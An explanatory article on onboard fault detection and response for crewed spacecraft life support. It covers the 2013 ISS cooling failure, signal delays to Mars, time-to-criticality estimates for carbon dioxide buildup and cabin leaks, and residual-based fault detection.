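# Automated fault response for spacecraft and habitat life support: pre-authorised actions, escalation to crew, and digital twins

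## How crews are kept alive today, and what distance changes

In automated fault response, onboard software detects a fault in spacecraft equipment, locates it and returns the vehicle to a safe state. Engineers call this fault detection, isolation and recovery, or FDIR. Robotic probes have relied on it for decades. On a crewed vehicle, FDIR also protects people, and the crew shares the work of responding to faults with the software and the ground, meaning mission control and the engineers on Earth who support it.

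So far, ground controllers have done most of that job, which works while the crew is close to Earth. A crew near Mars may wait forty minutes for an answer, and some faults will cause damage sooner. Designers therefore have to decide before launch which responses the onboard system may carry out without further approval (pre-authorised mitigations), and when it must pass the decision to the crew, or the crew must pass it to ground controllers (escalation).

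### Air, power and cooling

The life support system, which NASA calls the environmental control and life support system (ECLSS), keeps cabin air, pressure, temperature and water fit for people. Each person breathes out roughly a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day, and on the International Space Station machines remove it by pulling cabin air through beds of absorbent material. Other machines split water with an electric current to make oxygen, and recover water from urine and humidity. Fans keep the air moving because warm air does not rise in weightlessness, and without them a sleeper's exhaled carbon dioxide would collect around the face.

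All of this runs on electricity. Solar arrays supply it, batteries take over when the station is in Earth's shadow, and switches and converters deliver it at the right voltage. These devices give off heat, as do computers, pumps and people. A vacuum can't carry heat away by convection, so the thermal control system collects it in circulating fluid and radiates it into space. The loops outside the cabin use ammonia, which stays liquid at much lower temperatures than water. Because ammonia is poisonous, the loops inside use water, and heat exchangers pass the heat from the water to the ammonia.

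Each system needs the others. Carbon dioxide removal needs power for its fans, valves and heaters, the power converters need cooling, and the cooling pumps need power. A failure in December 2013 strained these systems. *Safe Human Expeditions Beyond Low Earth Orbit (LEO)* (Valinia, Allen and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs the failure from more than 90 documents, in a study for the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which independently assesses the agency's high-risk projects. *NASA Engineering and Safety Center 2021 Study* (Vera, McTigue and colleagues, 2022) gives further detail.

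One of the station's two ammonia loops, Loop A, became too cold. FDIR software shut it down because ammonia that is too cold can freeze the water in a heat exchanger and break the barrier between them, letting ammonia through towards the crew. But the shutdown risked overheating, because one loop cannot cool the whole station, and the electrical switches and converters cut out if they lose their cooling. Six alarms sounded in the first minute and more than 30 in the first half hour.

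### How the ground runs the station

Mission control told the crew at once that it had seen the alarms and that they should carry on with their normal schedule. Controllers in Houston worked out which equipment to move to Loop B and which to switch off. They also had to begin restarting the pump almost immediately. The restart worked, but the loop stayed too cold. A valve that regulates its temperature was about 30 degrees away from its commanded position. No sensor measured that position directly; the system calculated it from the flow rate. Controllers therefore had to infer the fault by moving the valve through a range of settings and watching how the loop responded. They spent seven days trying line heaters, other valves and power cycling before sending the crew outside to replace the pump module. Until preparations for that spacewalk began, the crew only had to power down some equipment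 at the end of their day.

That division of labour is typical. Software handles what cannot wait for a person, ground controllers do nearly all the monitoring and diagnosis, and the crew do the physical work under their direction. Buckland, Parisi and colleagues write in *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* that station crews usually have no access to the telemetry (the stream of sensor readings) that controllers watch, and that nobody expects them to monitor it. When the crew carry out a procedure, controllers follow along and often speak the steps aloud. Controllers also sometimes reconfigure equipment to test a theory without the crew knowing.

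*Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) recounts a false alarm in January 2015 that drew on all three. An alarm on the station indicated a toxic atmosphere, possibly from ammonia leaking through a heat exchanger in the Node 2 module. Software stopped the ventilation, and the crew isolated themselves in the Russian segment. The signs that should accompany a real leak never appeared, and controllers traced the alarm to a false indication from a data-handling unit. Switching that unit off and on cleared the fault, and air measurements found no ammonia. The automatic response was right given the data available to the software, but people with much more information had to establish that the crew could return.

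Vera (2025), in *From Space to Street*, counts about 70 flight controllers across three daily shifts, 22 console disciplines (specialist posts, each covering one area such as power or life support) and about 660 years of combined console experience. That total appears to combine roughly 500 years from the operators in the control room and its support rooms with 161 from the engineers of the Mission Evaluation Room, who know how the hardware was built.

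Older NASA papers count ground staff differently. Valinia and colleagues write of more than 80 experts on duty with over 600 years of combined experience, and their table lists 85 experts with about 660 years. *Information Systems for Crew-Led Operations Beyond Low-Earth Orbit*, by McTigue, Panontin and colleagues, mentions only 15 to 20 flight controllers, working round the clock in three shifts, and treats the support rooms as an addition. The counts seem to differ mostly because authors include different rooms. Vera's own breakdown, with more than 50 operators and more than 30 engineers on console, adds up to more than 80, in line with Valinia's figure.

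By comparison, Valinia and colleagues estimate that a notional Mars crew of four would have about 91 years of relevant experience between them, based on the astronauts then eligible for flight. This comparison overstates the crew's expertise. A flight controller trains for about two years on one system and then uses that knowledge every working day. An astronaut's training covers life support, power, robotics, medicine, spacewalking, photography and a dozen other subjects, and some of it will have faded by the time a fault requires it. In the slides for their 2022 conference talk, Buckland and colleagues quote a training expert who points out that four people with 25 years of experience each cannot replace ten people with ten years each at ten different consoles, although both groups have a century of experience in total.

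### Signal delays and blackouts

Radio travels at the speed of light, just under 300,000 kilometres a second, so distance sets a minimum delay that no equipment can shorten.

| Where the crew is | Distance the signal covers | One way | There and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit, directly overhead | about 400 km | 0.001 s | 0.003 s |
| Low Earth orbit, through a relay satellite | about 72,000 km | 0.24 s | 0.48 s |
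| The Moon | about 384,000 km | 1.3 s | 2.6 s |
| Mars at its closest | about 56 million km | 3.1 min | 6.3 min |
| Mars at its farthest | about 402 million km | 22.4 min | 45 min |

The Mars distances in the table come from Valinia and colleagues, converted from miles. They list delays of 4 to about 24 minutes, slightly longer than the delays obtained by dividing the distances by the speed of light. McBrayer, Chai and Judd computed the delay along four complete trajectories in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions* and found a maximum of about 22 minutes one way, which is consistent with the table.

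Real communication delays are longer than the travel time of light alone. Vera and colleagues list a round trip of about 1.5 seconds for the station and 3 seconds for Apollo, and tentatively give 6 to 12 seconds for the coming lunar missions. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a study of servicing equipment in orbit, attributes such extra delay to video encoding, ground routing and the time people need to authorise a command. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) assumes a much longer wait at the Moon, with a reply from Earth taking about five minutes. Light accounts for less than three seconds of that, so nearly all of it would have to come from relaying, processing and human decisions. The distinction matters for design because better staffing or faster approval can shorten a five-minute wait at the Moon, but not the forty-minute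 light delay at Mars.

Even when crew and ground can still talk, delay reduces how many exchanges they can have. Valinia and colleagues count 154 exchanges in an hour and 44 minutes during a docking problem on Apollo 14, or about one every 40 seconds. With Mars at its farthest from Earth, the same period would allow only two questions and their answers.

There are also periods with no contact at all. A spacecraft circling the Moon at the height of the Apollo command modules, about 110 kilometres, completes an orbit every two hours, and the Moon blocks its path to Earth for around 45 minutes of each one. Relay satellites can fill such gaps, as they do for the space station. At Mars the crew may also lose touch with each other. McBrayer and colleagues modelled two astronauts on the surface and two in a long, stretched orbit. The orbiting vehicle had a direct view of a northern landing site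 for 7 hours 50 minutes at a time on average, followed by gaps of nearly 17 hours. For a southern site, the gaps were nine and a half hours.

The longest communication outage comes at solar conjunction, about every 26 months, when Earth and Mars are on opposite sides of the Sun. Charged particles around the Sun distort signals that pass near it, so the length of the outage depends on how close to the Sun a given radio band still works. McBrayer and colleagues find that the outage lasts an average of 3 days if the link works to within one degree of the Sun, 12 days if the limit is two degrees, and 67 days if it is ten. With a two-degree limit, every mission they modelled has one such outage. It lasts about 13 days for crews on long stays, who are at Mars when it happens, and about three weeks for crews on short visits, who are on their way home. A relay placed well ahead of or behind Earth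 on its orbit could pass signals around the Sun, but would add about five minutes to the one-way delay.

Robotic missions wait out a conjunction. In *Mars Missions Stop in Their Tracks*, *Space.com*'s report on the 2019 conjunction, Roy Gladden, manager of NASA's Mars Relay Network, explains that engineers send no commands because a spacecraft might act on a corrupted one. The Curiosity rover stopped driving during that period. A crew's life support would have to keep running for the full two weeks, even if faults occurred.

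Distance also reduces the rate at which a vehicle can send data to Earth. According to Valinia and colleagues, the station generates some 300,000 pieces of data every ten seconds and sends down a tenth of them, and controllers fetch the rest when they need it. When they wrote, the station's downlink carried 300 megabits a second, while links from Mars to Earth carried between 1 and 5. Engineers on Earth would have much less data about the vehicle, and it would be out of date.

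### The record of anomalies and alarms

Whether this matters depends on how often something breaks that nobody planned for. Mission reports from the 11 crewed Apollo missions list 362 anomalies, which include any off-nominal behaviour, benign or deadly. NASA analysts Buckland and colleagues class 35 of these as significant. They combined incidents that the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center had listed as significant with problems that specialists judged to have needed urgent diagnosis. That is about three significant anomalies per mission, and ten of the 11 missions had at least one.

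Valinia and colleagues found 67 high-priority entries from 2002 to 2019 in the station engineers' database of items for investigation (Vera gives 68). Of these, 33 were vehicle faults that needed urgent diagnosis. The average usually given is 1.7 a year, but the rate fell over time, from three to four a year in the station's first six years, the "burn-in" phase. A Mars mission of two to three years would fall entirely within its own vehicle's burn-in phase.

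A Class 2 alarm, or warning, means that the crew or the ground must act immediately to prevent injury, death or damage to the station. Vera reports 660 in all and an average of 29 a year; Valinia and colleagues leave 2001 out of that average. Alarms do not match faults one for one, because a single failure can set off dozens, as the cooling loop did, and a bad sensor reading can set one off when nothing else is wrong.

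Valinia and colleagues conclude that the chance of a high-consequence problem of uncertain origin during the transit to Mars is, conservatively, above 50%. A simple calculation gives a similar result. If urgent incidents occur at random at an average rate of 1.7 a year, the probability of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−1.7*t*), which is 57% for a six-month transit and 72% for a nine-month one. At a burn-in rate of 3.5 a year, the six-month probability is 83%.

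The station's rate may be too high for a Mars ship, because the station is far larger than any planned transit vehicle and crews assembled it while living in it. But Apollo spacecraft were small and flew for 12 days at most, and they still averaged three significant incidents per flight. Both counts also depend on someone's judgement of what was urgent. Even so, a crew could expect a three-year mission without one such incident only if the station's rate were several times too high.

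### Why NASA rates the risk high

NASA's Human System Risk Board tracks about 30 risks to people in spaceflight. One is the "risk of adverse outcomes due to inadequate human-systems integration architecture". The architecture is the arrangement of crew, vehicle systems, ground experts, data and communications that a mission uses to carry out complex operations and deal with emergencies. The risk is that the crew, with less help from Earth, will fail to respond adequately to an unforeseen critical malfunction, or will make an error in a safety-critical procedure and nobody will catch it.

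The board scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for consequence. In their slides, Buckland and colleagues list the likelihood as 5 for every type of mission. The consequence score rises from 2 in low Earth orbit and lunar orbit to 3 for missions that land on the Moon, 4 for a preparatory Mars mission of under a year, and 5 for a full Mars mission of two to three years. NASA accepts the risk in low Earth orbit, where ground controllers can step in, spare parts arrive regularly and the crew can be home within hours. Buckland and colleagues argue that the same malfunctions can kill the crew on lunar missions longer than 30 days and on any Mars mission, because the help that crews now rely on to contain them arrives late or never.

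*Risk trade-space analysis for safe human expeditions to Mars* (Valinia, Folta and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the study, estimates that a fast round trip of about a year would cut the number of failures by a factor of two to three. The delay and the lack of resupply would remain. The paper acknowledges that its curves are rough, and that the line for unresolved anomalies is hypothetical because no one has flown such a mission. There are few close comparisons on Earth to calibrate it with. Submarines go for long periods without contact but carry large crews with the relevant expertise, and climbers on Everest are few but soon come down.

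Buckland and colleagues also argue that more reliable hardware, artificial intelligence, delayed help from mission control, and more training are each insufficient alone, and that a mission far from Earth needs progress on all four. Their assessment of artificial intelligence dates from 2022, and the tools have changed a good deal since then. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions* describes a NASA request asking companies what they could offer in onboard tools that combine physical models, engineering knowledge and machine learning to support diagnosis led by the crew. The request was for planning only, with no contract attached.

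### Who responds, near and far

Vera outlines four layers of fault response. In the first, FDIR software automatically stops a pump or closes off ventilation. The second consists of pre-loaded responses that engineers write and check in advance. The third layer is the crew, and the fourth is the ground.

Pre-loaded responses have a limit that matters more as distance from Earth grows. Vera notes that procedures are "one failure deep", meaning that each assumes only one thing has gone wrong. Flight controllers also consider what the next worst failure would be and whether two symptoms share a cause. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* gives an example from an imagined uncrewed outpost. When a power unit trips, the existing procedure is to reset it three times, then stop and wait for Earth to send a new procedure. The resets cannot help because a module inside the unit has failed.

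On the station such a pause does little harm, because the fourth layer is always available. Vera's sketch gives no percentages for how the work shifts between layers farther from Earth, but he and his colleagues have published a rough scale. Wu reproduces it in *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot* and specifies that the delays are round-trip and notional.

| Round-trip delay | What the crew must take over | What the ground still does |
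|---|---|---|
| about 1.5 s | Very little | Near-full command of the vehicle |
| about 3 s | Piloting | Oversight, decision support, problem solving |
| 5–10 s | Complex tasks without real-time help, such as assembly and repair | Decision support, problem solving |
| 1–5 min | Time-critical decisions, such as restarting a critical system | Problem solving |
| about 10 min | Managing the state of the vehicle, including urgent faults of unknown origin | Analysis and strategy |

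The Moon falls around the third row of this scale, and Mars falls in the last row for most of a mission. Vera and colleagues caution that there is almost no research or experience with such tasks under such delays, so the boundaries between the rows are informed guesses.

They also replayed the 2013 cooling failure as if it had happened on the way to Mars. The alarms take 20 minutes to reach Earth, engineers work on the problem for 15, and their advice takes another 20 to come back, so it is based on data that is 55 minutes old when it arrives. The pump restart could not have waited that long. The crew would have had to begin it themselves, with more than 30 alarms sounding and no direct reading of the valve that had failed. Engineers on Earth could have contributed to much of the seven days of troubleshooting that followed, even with the delay. Vera's plan for Mars also divides the work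 by urgency. Onboard systems automate as much as they safely can and work with the crew on the rest, while ground teams still handle everything that is not urgent.

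## How long a fault can wait for a human

In the Mars replay of the 2013 cooling failure, the pump had to be restarted within minutes, but much of the troubleshooting could wait for Earth. Designers estimate the deadline for each fault before flight to decide which responses can wait for a person.

### Time to criticality and time to effect

*Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, 2018) defines time to criticality as the time from the first sign of a problem until the problem critically affects operations because no human has responded. The first sign, such as a falling pressure reading, may come well after the part broke. Automatic responses still happen during this time, so adding one can lengthen the time to criticality.

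*Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless and colleagues, 2024) defines time to effect as the time between a failure or hazard occurring and its affecting the system or the crew. The effect need not be critical. When a coolant pump stops, the time to effect is the seconds it takes for the flow to drop. The time to criticality is longer, because the electronics that the pump cools take longer to overheat.

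NASA's documents do not use the terms consistently. In a draft fault management handbook, NASA (2012) measures time to criticality from the failure to the point when an effect irrevocably compromises one of the system's objectives. A checklist in NASA's *Software Certification in Human-Rated Missions* calls for time-to-effect analyses to show that safing (reducing or switching off a faulty subsystem to protect critical ones) can deal with a hazard in time. Time to effect in this sense is close to what Badger means by time to criticality. Anyone comparing two such figures has to check where each measurement starts and ends.

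### The timing test

Designers can leave a human in charge of a fault only if

detection + diagnosis + signal travel both ways + decision + action < time to criticality

Action time here includes the time the remedy needs to take effect. If time is counted from the first sign of a fault, detection time is only the delay before a person or system notices that sign. Signal travel time is practically zero for a crew member on board, but for a controller on Earth it is the round-trip delay plus any wait for a communications blackout to end.

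*Fault Management Metrics*, by Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues, describes the same test as a race between the effects of a failure and the response to it, counting every step from detection onwards. It treats the result as a probability because every term varies. A response that beats the deadline by ten minutes on average will still sometimes miss it, so designers need to know how slow each step could be. NASA's checklist therefore includes worst-case timing under degraded conditions and a comparison of crew procedure times with the time to effect. NASA's *Safety-Critical Software Design Requirements* also require software to respond to any off-nominal condition within the time needed to prevent a hazardous event.

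Diagnosis alone can use up the available time. Johnson and colleagues give the example of an actuator that does not move. The fault could lie in the actuator, its control electronics or the flight computer, so the software switches to a spare for each in turn, waiting after each switch to see whether the actuator responds. This works only if the software replaces the faulty part before the system fails. If controllers on Earth sent these commands one at a time, with Mars near its farthest from Earth, each attempt would take about 44 minutes, and three would take more than two hours. Sending all three commands at once, with instructions to stop when one works, would save most of that time, but the vehicle would then be making the decisions.

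Badger notes that during launch and atmospheric entry, a failure can become catastrophic before even the crew have time to react. The Space Shuttle carried separate backup flight software for those phases, as does Orion, NASA's capsule for lunar missions. The space station has no such backup because its faults generally develop more slowly. When a fault would take effect quickly, Hodson and colleagues recommend relying more on onboard autonomy and on failure masking, which prevents a failed component from passing its errors to others.

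Designers have also left people work that software could have done. Badger explains that this kept the software simpler and the computers smaller in low Earth orbit, where expected gaps in contact typically lasted under ten minutes. This approach depended on the ground being able to answer quickly.

### When carbon dioxide removal stops

Suppose that carbon dioxide removal stops with four people in a cabin of 100 cubic metres, about the size of a large space station module. NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2023) gives an output of 1.04 kg per person per day, including half an hour of hard exercise. Four people therefore add about 173 grams an hour, or 3.94 moles. The ideal gas law converts this into a rise in partial pressure, the part of the total pressure that one gas contributes:

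Δp = nRT/V = 3.94 × 8.314 × 295 / 100 ≈ 97 pascals

Here *n* is the number of moles, *R* the gas constant, *T* the temperature (295 kelvin, or 22 °C) and *V* the volume. Spaceflight doctors usually measure pressure in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). NASA's *Habitable Atmosphere* (2023) gives one atmosphere as 760 mmHg or 101.3 kilopascals (kPa), so the carbon dioxide pressure rises by about 0.72 mmHg an hour. In Orion, which has a pressurised volume of just under 20 cubic metres, the same four people would raise it by about 3.7 mmHg an hour.

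The next table starts both cabins at 2 mmHg.

| Level | What it marks | 100 m³ | Orion's volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mmHg | NASA's current limit, as a one-hour average | 1.4 hours | 16 minutes |
| 4.5 mmHg | Crews have reported nausea, fatigue and poor sleep above this | 3.5 hours | 41 minutes |
| 7.5 mmHg | Top of the range that earlier requirements accepted | 7.6 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 14.9 mmHg | Reached on Apollo 13 | 18 hours | 3.5 hours |

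The times in the first row are for the level itself to cross the limit. In the larger cabin, the one-hour average crosses it about half an hour later.

The time to criticality in the larger cabin could be anything from 1.4 to 18 hours, depending on which row counts as critical. The 3 mmHg limit is a poor candidate for an emergency threshold, because NASA set it to keep the incidence of headaches below 1.4%. The station often exceeds it. Evans (2025), in *Carbon dioxide as a multisystem threat in long duration spaceflight*, gives a typical range there of 2.3 to 5.3 mmHg. (Evans also gives a peak of 14.9 for the station, but NASA reports a station range of 1 to 9 and attributes 14.9 to Apollo 13, so the peak may be a mix-up.)

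The crew may have to diagnose the fault, so their ability to think matters more here than their comfort. NASA calls the research on how carbon dioxide affects thinking conflicting, but cites recent studies in which astronaut-like volunteers and submarine officers performed no worse as carbon dioxide rose to levels usual on spacecraft and submarines. The Apollo 13 crew could still follow instructions from the ground to build an adapter for their air filters, and the level then dropped to 1 mmHg. All this suggests that a crew in the larger cabin would have several hours to work.

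That is long enough to consult Earth. A 44-minute signal round trip and the 15 minutes of analysis assumed in the Mars replay take about an hour, which leaves some time for the repair even under the 3 mmHg limit. In a cabin of Orion's volume, the same fault with the same crew would push the level past 4.5 mmHg before the first reply arrived, so the crew or the software would have to start responding without advice from Earth.

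The time available to respond also depends on when someone notices the fault. Suppose that 4.5 mmHg of carbon dioxide counts as critical, and that nobody notices anything until an alarm sounds at 3 mmHg. The draft handbook measures time to criticality from the failure, which gives 3.5 hours in the larger cabin. Badger measures it from the first sign, here the alarm, which leaves people only 2.1 hours to respond. A sensor that detected the stopped fan at once would give them the full 3.5 hours. NASA notes that fixed sensors can miss local build-ups, so carbon dioxide sensors may also be late.

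The crew can slow the rise in carbon dioxide. A person exercising hard gives off about seven times as much of it as one going about normal tasks, so cancelling one half-hour exercise session avoids a rise of about 0.5 mmHg in the larger cabin and gives the crew roughly 45 more minutes. If all four were asleep, the level would rise by only 0.46 mmHg an hour.

Running out of oxygen takes longer. At NASA's consumption figure of 0.82 kg per person per day, the oxygen pressure in the larger cabin falls by about 0.8 mmHg an hour. NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023) gives a target range of 145 to 155 mmHg, so with no new oxygen the pressure would take about 13 hours to fall from the top of that range to the bottom.

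### When the cabin leaks

Now suppose that the same 100-cubic-metre cabin has a hole of one square centimetre. With a vacuum outside, air accelerates to the speed of sound at the narrowest point of the hole and can go no faster there. Engineers call this choked flow. The mass of air leaving each second is then proportional to the pressure in the cabin, so the pressure falls by the same fraction in each equal interval:

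dP/dt = −P/τ, which gives P(t) = P₀e^(−t/τ), with τ = V/(kA)

*V* is the volume of the cabin, *A* the area of the hole, and *k* a speed that depends on the gas and its temperature. For air, *k* is 0.685 × √(287 × *T*), or about 199 metres a second at 22 °C. In effect the hole removes 20 litres of cabin air every second, whatever the pressure. The time constant τ is 100 / (199 × 0.0001) ≈ 5,000 seconds, or 84 minutes. The time for the pressure to fall from 101 to 70 kPa is

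t = τ ln(P₀/P) = 84 × ln(101/70) ≈ 31 minutes

This assumes a smooth-edged hole, a steady temperature and no gas added from tanks. A ragged hole that let through a fifth less air would extend the time to about 38 minutes.

A pressure of 70 kPa is equivalent to an altitude of about 3,000 metres. Most people can function there, but the oxygen pressure is down to about 110 mmHg, having fallen below NASA's target range within eight minutes of the leak starting. The web edition of NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* also gives 34.5 to 103 kPa as the range of total pressure that people can tolerate indefinitely. The pressure would take 90 minutes to fall to the bottom of that range, but ordinary air at 34.5 kPa has only a third of its sea-level oxygen pressure. The crew would be in danger well before then unless the life support system added oxygen.

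If a signal takes 44 minutes to travel to Earth and back, the cabin pressure will have fallen to 60 kPa when the first reply arrives, even if Earth answers instantly. If ground controllers spend 15 minutes on analysis, it will have fallen to 50 kPa. They therefore cannot stop this leak in time. They might be able to help if the hole were half as wide, because it would have a quarter of the area and the pressure would take two hours to fall to 70 kPa. In a cabin of Orion's volume, the original hole would lower the pressure to 70 kPa in six minutes.

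Badger lists the station's current time to criticality for a hull breach as seconds. A hole would have to be about nine centimetres across to bring the 100-cubic-metre cabin down to 70 kPa in half a minute, and wider still in a larger volume. The entry is reasonable as a worst case, but it greatly understates the time a crew would have to respond to a small leak.

### The 2018 dormancy study

Badger and contributors from across NASA asked what a crewed ship must do autonomously during dormancy, when nobody is aboard but the ship must stay fit for the crew's return. They assumed a stay of about 500 days at Mars, with the ship waiting in orbit while the crew work on the surface. Solar conjunction cuts off communication with Earth during that wait.

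For each subsystem, they estimated four quantities, which they call autonomy drivers. The mean time between commands covers routine human commands and responses to known faults. The mean time between "interference" measures how often people have to step in because something unexpected has happened or a model does not match reality. The mean time between telemetry measures how often ground control needs data to monitor the subsystem properly. The fourth is time to criticality.

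The mission imposes three requirements. The ship must operate without ground control for two to three weeks at a time. Each subsystem must go more than an hour without sending telemetry, because Mars blocks the signal for about an hour of each two-hour orbit. Each subsystem must also have a time to criticality of "several hours or more", so that during conjunction the crew on the surface can intervene when they next have contact with the ship.

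The table gives the study's estimates of present practice, mostly on the space station, followed by the values it wants for the Mars ship.

| Task | Between commands | Between interventions | Between telemetry | Time to criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioning and cleaning | minutes → days to months | days → weeks to months | minutes → weeks to months | minutes to months → hours to months |
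| Pressure | minutes → weeks to months | days to weeks → weeks to months | seconds to minutes → weeks to months | minutes to hours → hours |
| Water | hours → weeks to months | days → weeks to months | minutes → months | minutes (leak) to weeks (quality) → hours (leak) to months (quality) |
| Power generation | a day to a week → months | months to years → no change | seconds to minutes → hours to days | hours to days → no change |
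| Energy storage | months → months to years | months to years → years | seconds to minutes → hours to days | milliseconds to years → hours to years |
| Power distribution | months → months to years | months → months to years | seconds to minutes → hours to days | milliseconds → hours to years |

The station's air and pressure equipment needs human commands every few minutes, so a dormant ship has to automate routine work that people now do. Power equipment already runs for months without a command, but a short circuit can do its damage in milliseconds. Fire, toxic air and a hull breach can now wait only seconds for a human, and cooling faults can wait "minutes to hours". The study's target is hours for all of them.

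These values are orders of magnitude. The desired values combine the mission requirements with specialists' judgement of what is feasible, and some do not meet the first requirement. Ground control would still want power data every few hours or days and send daily commands to adjust heat rejection after a failure. Neither is possible during a conjunction of two to three weeks, so the surface crew or the onboard software would have to take over both jobs.

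The figure of "several hours" also depends on the orbit, because Badger's rule is that the time to criticality must exceed the longest blackout between the surface crew and the ship. On the elongated orbit that McBrayer and colleagues modelled, blackouts last up to 17 hours, so the time to criticality would have to be longer than that.

The study mistakenly uses "reduce" in places where its tables show that autonomy should lengthen the time to criticality. For communications, for example, the text calls for a reduction, but the table shows an increase from minutes or hours to days.

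### Buying time

The simplest way for designers to lengthen the time to criticality is to add a buffer. A larger cabin slows the build-up of carbon dioxide and the loss of pressure. When solar arrays fail, the time available depends on how much energy the ship's batteries hold. Software can extend that time by switching off less important equipment and connecting other batteries. Buffers generally add mass, which is the main argument against relying on them alone.

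In an example Badger describes, the station's three command computers send updates to the motors that turn its solar arrays towards the Sun. If the motors lose contact with all three computers, they keep turning. The arrays drift out of alignment only gradually, so the station does not have to switch to its batteries at once. Designers gained this time by keeping some of the control software out of the central computers.

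Earlier warning helps too. Loose or damaged wiring can produce abnormal currents before it causes a short circuit. A power system that detected these currents could respond while the fault was still developing, instead of in the milliseconds after the short. Forecasts from live data, covered in a later section, also aim to provide earlier warning.

Wider limits allow more time to respond to a fault without new equipment. In the 100-cubic-metre cabin, carbon dioxide takes 1.4 hours to reach the present upper limit and 7.6 hours to reach the old one of 7.5 mmHg. A crew that accepted the old limit for a day during an emergency would gain about six hours, but would probably have some headaches.

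Safing gains time by giving up a function, and how much that loss matters depends on what the vehicle is doing. A ship in a quiet orbit can put a faulty subsystem into a safe state and wait for instructions. Badger contrasts this with two vehicles minutes from docking. If recovery from the safe state would take an hour, safing is then the wrong response, and the software has to restore the subsystem itself or switch to a spare that is already running.

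Designers can also remove the hazard. If no fluid on board can poison the crew, nobody needs a fast response to a toxic leak. Badger stresses deciding early how subsystems depend on each other, because poor coordination between them can cause emergencies. A failed electronics box may send a false sensor signal that triggers an emergency response elsewhere, leaving less time to criticality than the original fault would have. The station's false ammonia alarm in January 2015 was one such case.

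### Why an empty habitat can wait longer

Many life support deadlines disappear when the crew are away. Nobody is adding carbon dioxide or needs oxygen, so the faults in the first calculation can wait until shortly before the crew return. A leak matters only once it threatens equipment that needs air around it or uses up gas the ship cannot spare.

Controllers can therefore set much wider limits. In Badger's plan, the dormant ship shuts off its oxygen supply to reduce the risk of fire and uses nitrogen alone to hold a lower minimum pressure. It lets the cabin cool to slow the growth of microbes, and dries the air so that water does not condense on cold surfaces. The water recovery system is off. The modules are closed off from one another where possible, so that a fire or leak in one does not spread. A leaking module loses pressure faster when it is closed off, because it holds less air than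 the connected modules would together.

Having no crew aboard adds much less time to respond to faults in power, cooling and computing, since an empty ship still needs all three. A short circuit develops just as fast, and a coolant loop can still freeze. Fans must also keep running, because air sensors give misleading readings when the air around them isn't moving. An empty ship also has no one to replace a part, look behind a panel or smell smoke. Badger suggests that robots could do some of this work, but at the time of the study people directed or supervised everything the station's robots did.

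The extra time ends when the crew come back. Before they board, the ship has to restore pressure and oxygen, clear the gases given off by its materials, and warm the cabin. Pumps and fans that have been idle for months may not start. If nobody can confirm from outside that the air is safe, the crew will have to enter in protective equipment, possibly full pressure suits, and get life support working by hand.

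## From sensor readings to a named fault

Before anyone can repair a fault, they have to notice it and find its cause, and the timing test includes the time this takes. Engineers divide the work into four tasks. Detection establishes that something is wrong, isolation finds where in the vehicle the fault is, diagnosis identifies the cause, and prognosis predicts how long the equipment will keep working. Many papers use "isolation" and "diagnosis" interchangeably. In the 2013 cooling failure, alarms sounded within a minute and pointed to Loop A, but controllers needed a series of tests to trace the fault to one valve.

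A fault can be detected years before its cause is found. Engineers first noticed air leaking from the space station's Zvezda module in 2019, Scientific American reports. They suspect microscopic cracks in a small transfer tunnel, but repeated attempts to seal the leaks and identify their cause have failed. The station was losing about a pound of air (0.45 kg) a day when the rate suddenly doubled in early June 2026. By the choked-flow formula used earlier for a cabin leak, a single smooth hole only 0.17 mm wide would lose a pound a day, which helps explain why the cracks are hard to find.

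### Fixed limits and residuals

The simplest way to detect a fault is to compare each reading with a fixed limit, such as 3 mmHg for carbon dioxide. Limits need almost no computing power, and the crew can see at once why an alarm sounded. But a fault can develop for hours before any reading crosses its limit. Experienced flight controllers can spot trouble from an unusual combination of readings. *Monitoring Equipment Health Symptoms in the International Space Station (ISS), using FRAM* notes that such combinations are hard to list systematically. Thirty true-or-false readings have 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion.

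A residual is the difference between a measured value and the expected one:

r(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t)

Here *y* is the measurement, and *ŷ* is the value a model of healthy equipment gives for the same moment and commands. Residuals are most useful for equipment whose readings change a lot in normal use. *Requirements for an Autonomous Control Architecture for Advanced Life Support Systems* (Biswas, Bonasso and colleagues, 2005) describes a carbon dioxide remover with four beds of absorbent material. Two beds take up the gas while heat drives it out of the other two, and they swap roles several times a day. A fixed limit on bed temperature has to allow for every temperature in the normal cycle. A residual can reveal a bed that is too cool for its current point in the cycle, even if the same temperature would be normal an hour later.

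In *Automated Contingency Management for Water Recycling System* (2018), Tang, Niu and colleagues use residuals to tell sensor faults from equipment faults. If only one residual crosses its threshold, the software attributes the fault to the sensor and switches to another. If several cross at almost the same time, it attributes the fault to a component. This rule would correctly classify a simulated fault in *A Reliable Framework for Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2024), in which a leaking valve in a carbon dioxide removal bed disturbed the readings for bed temperature, carbon dioxide concentration and flow rate together.

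Under this rule, a component fault looks like a bad sensor when only one sensor monitors the component. A fault in a shared data-handling unit, like the one behind the station's false ammonia alarm in 2015, can corrupt several readings at once and look like a failed component.

Tang and colleagues set their fault threshold at a value that healthy equipment would cross 5% of the time. Because the software's estimate of the equipment's condition is uncertain, it declares a fault only when most of the estimated probability (95% in their simulation) lies beyond the threshold. In that simulation, a water filter began to clog at minute 500 and the software detected it at minute 601, when the filter's health indicator had fallen by about 1.5%. (The paper describes this indicator as the filter's resistance to flow, which should rise as a filter clogs.) A stricter threshold would have reduced false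 alarms but delayed detection. Even a low false-alarm rate adds up on a vehicle with thousands of sensors, which matters when choosing escalation thresholds.

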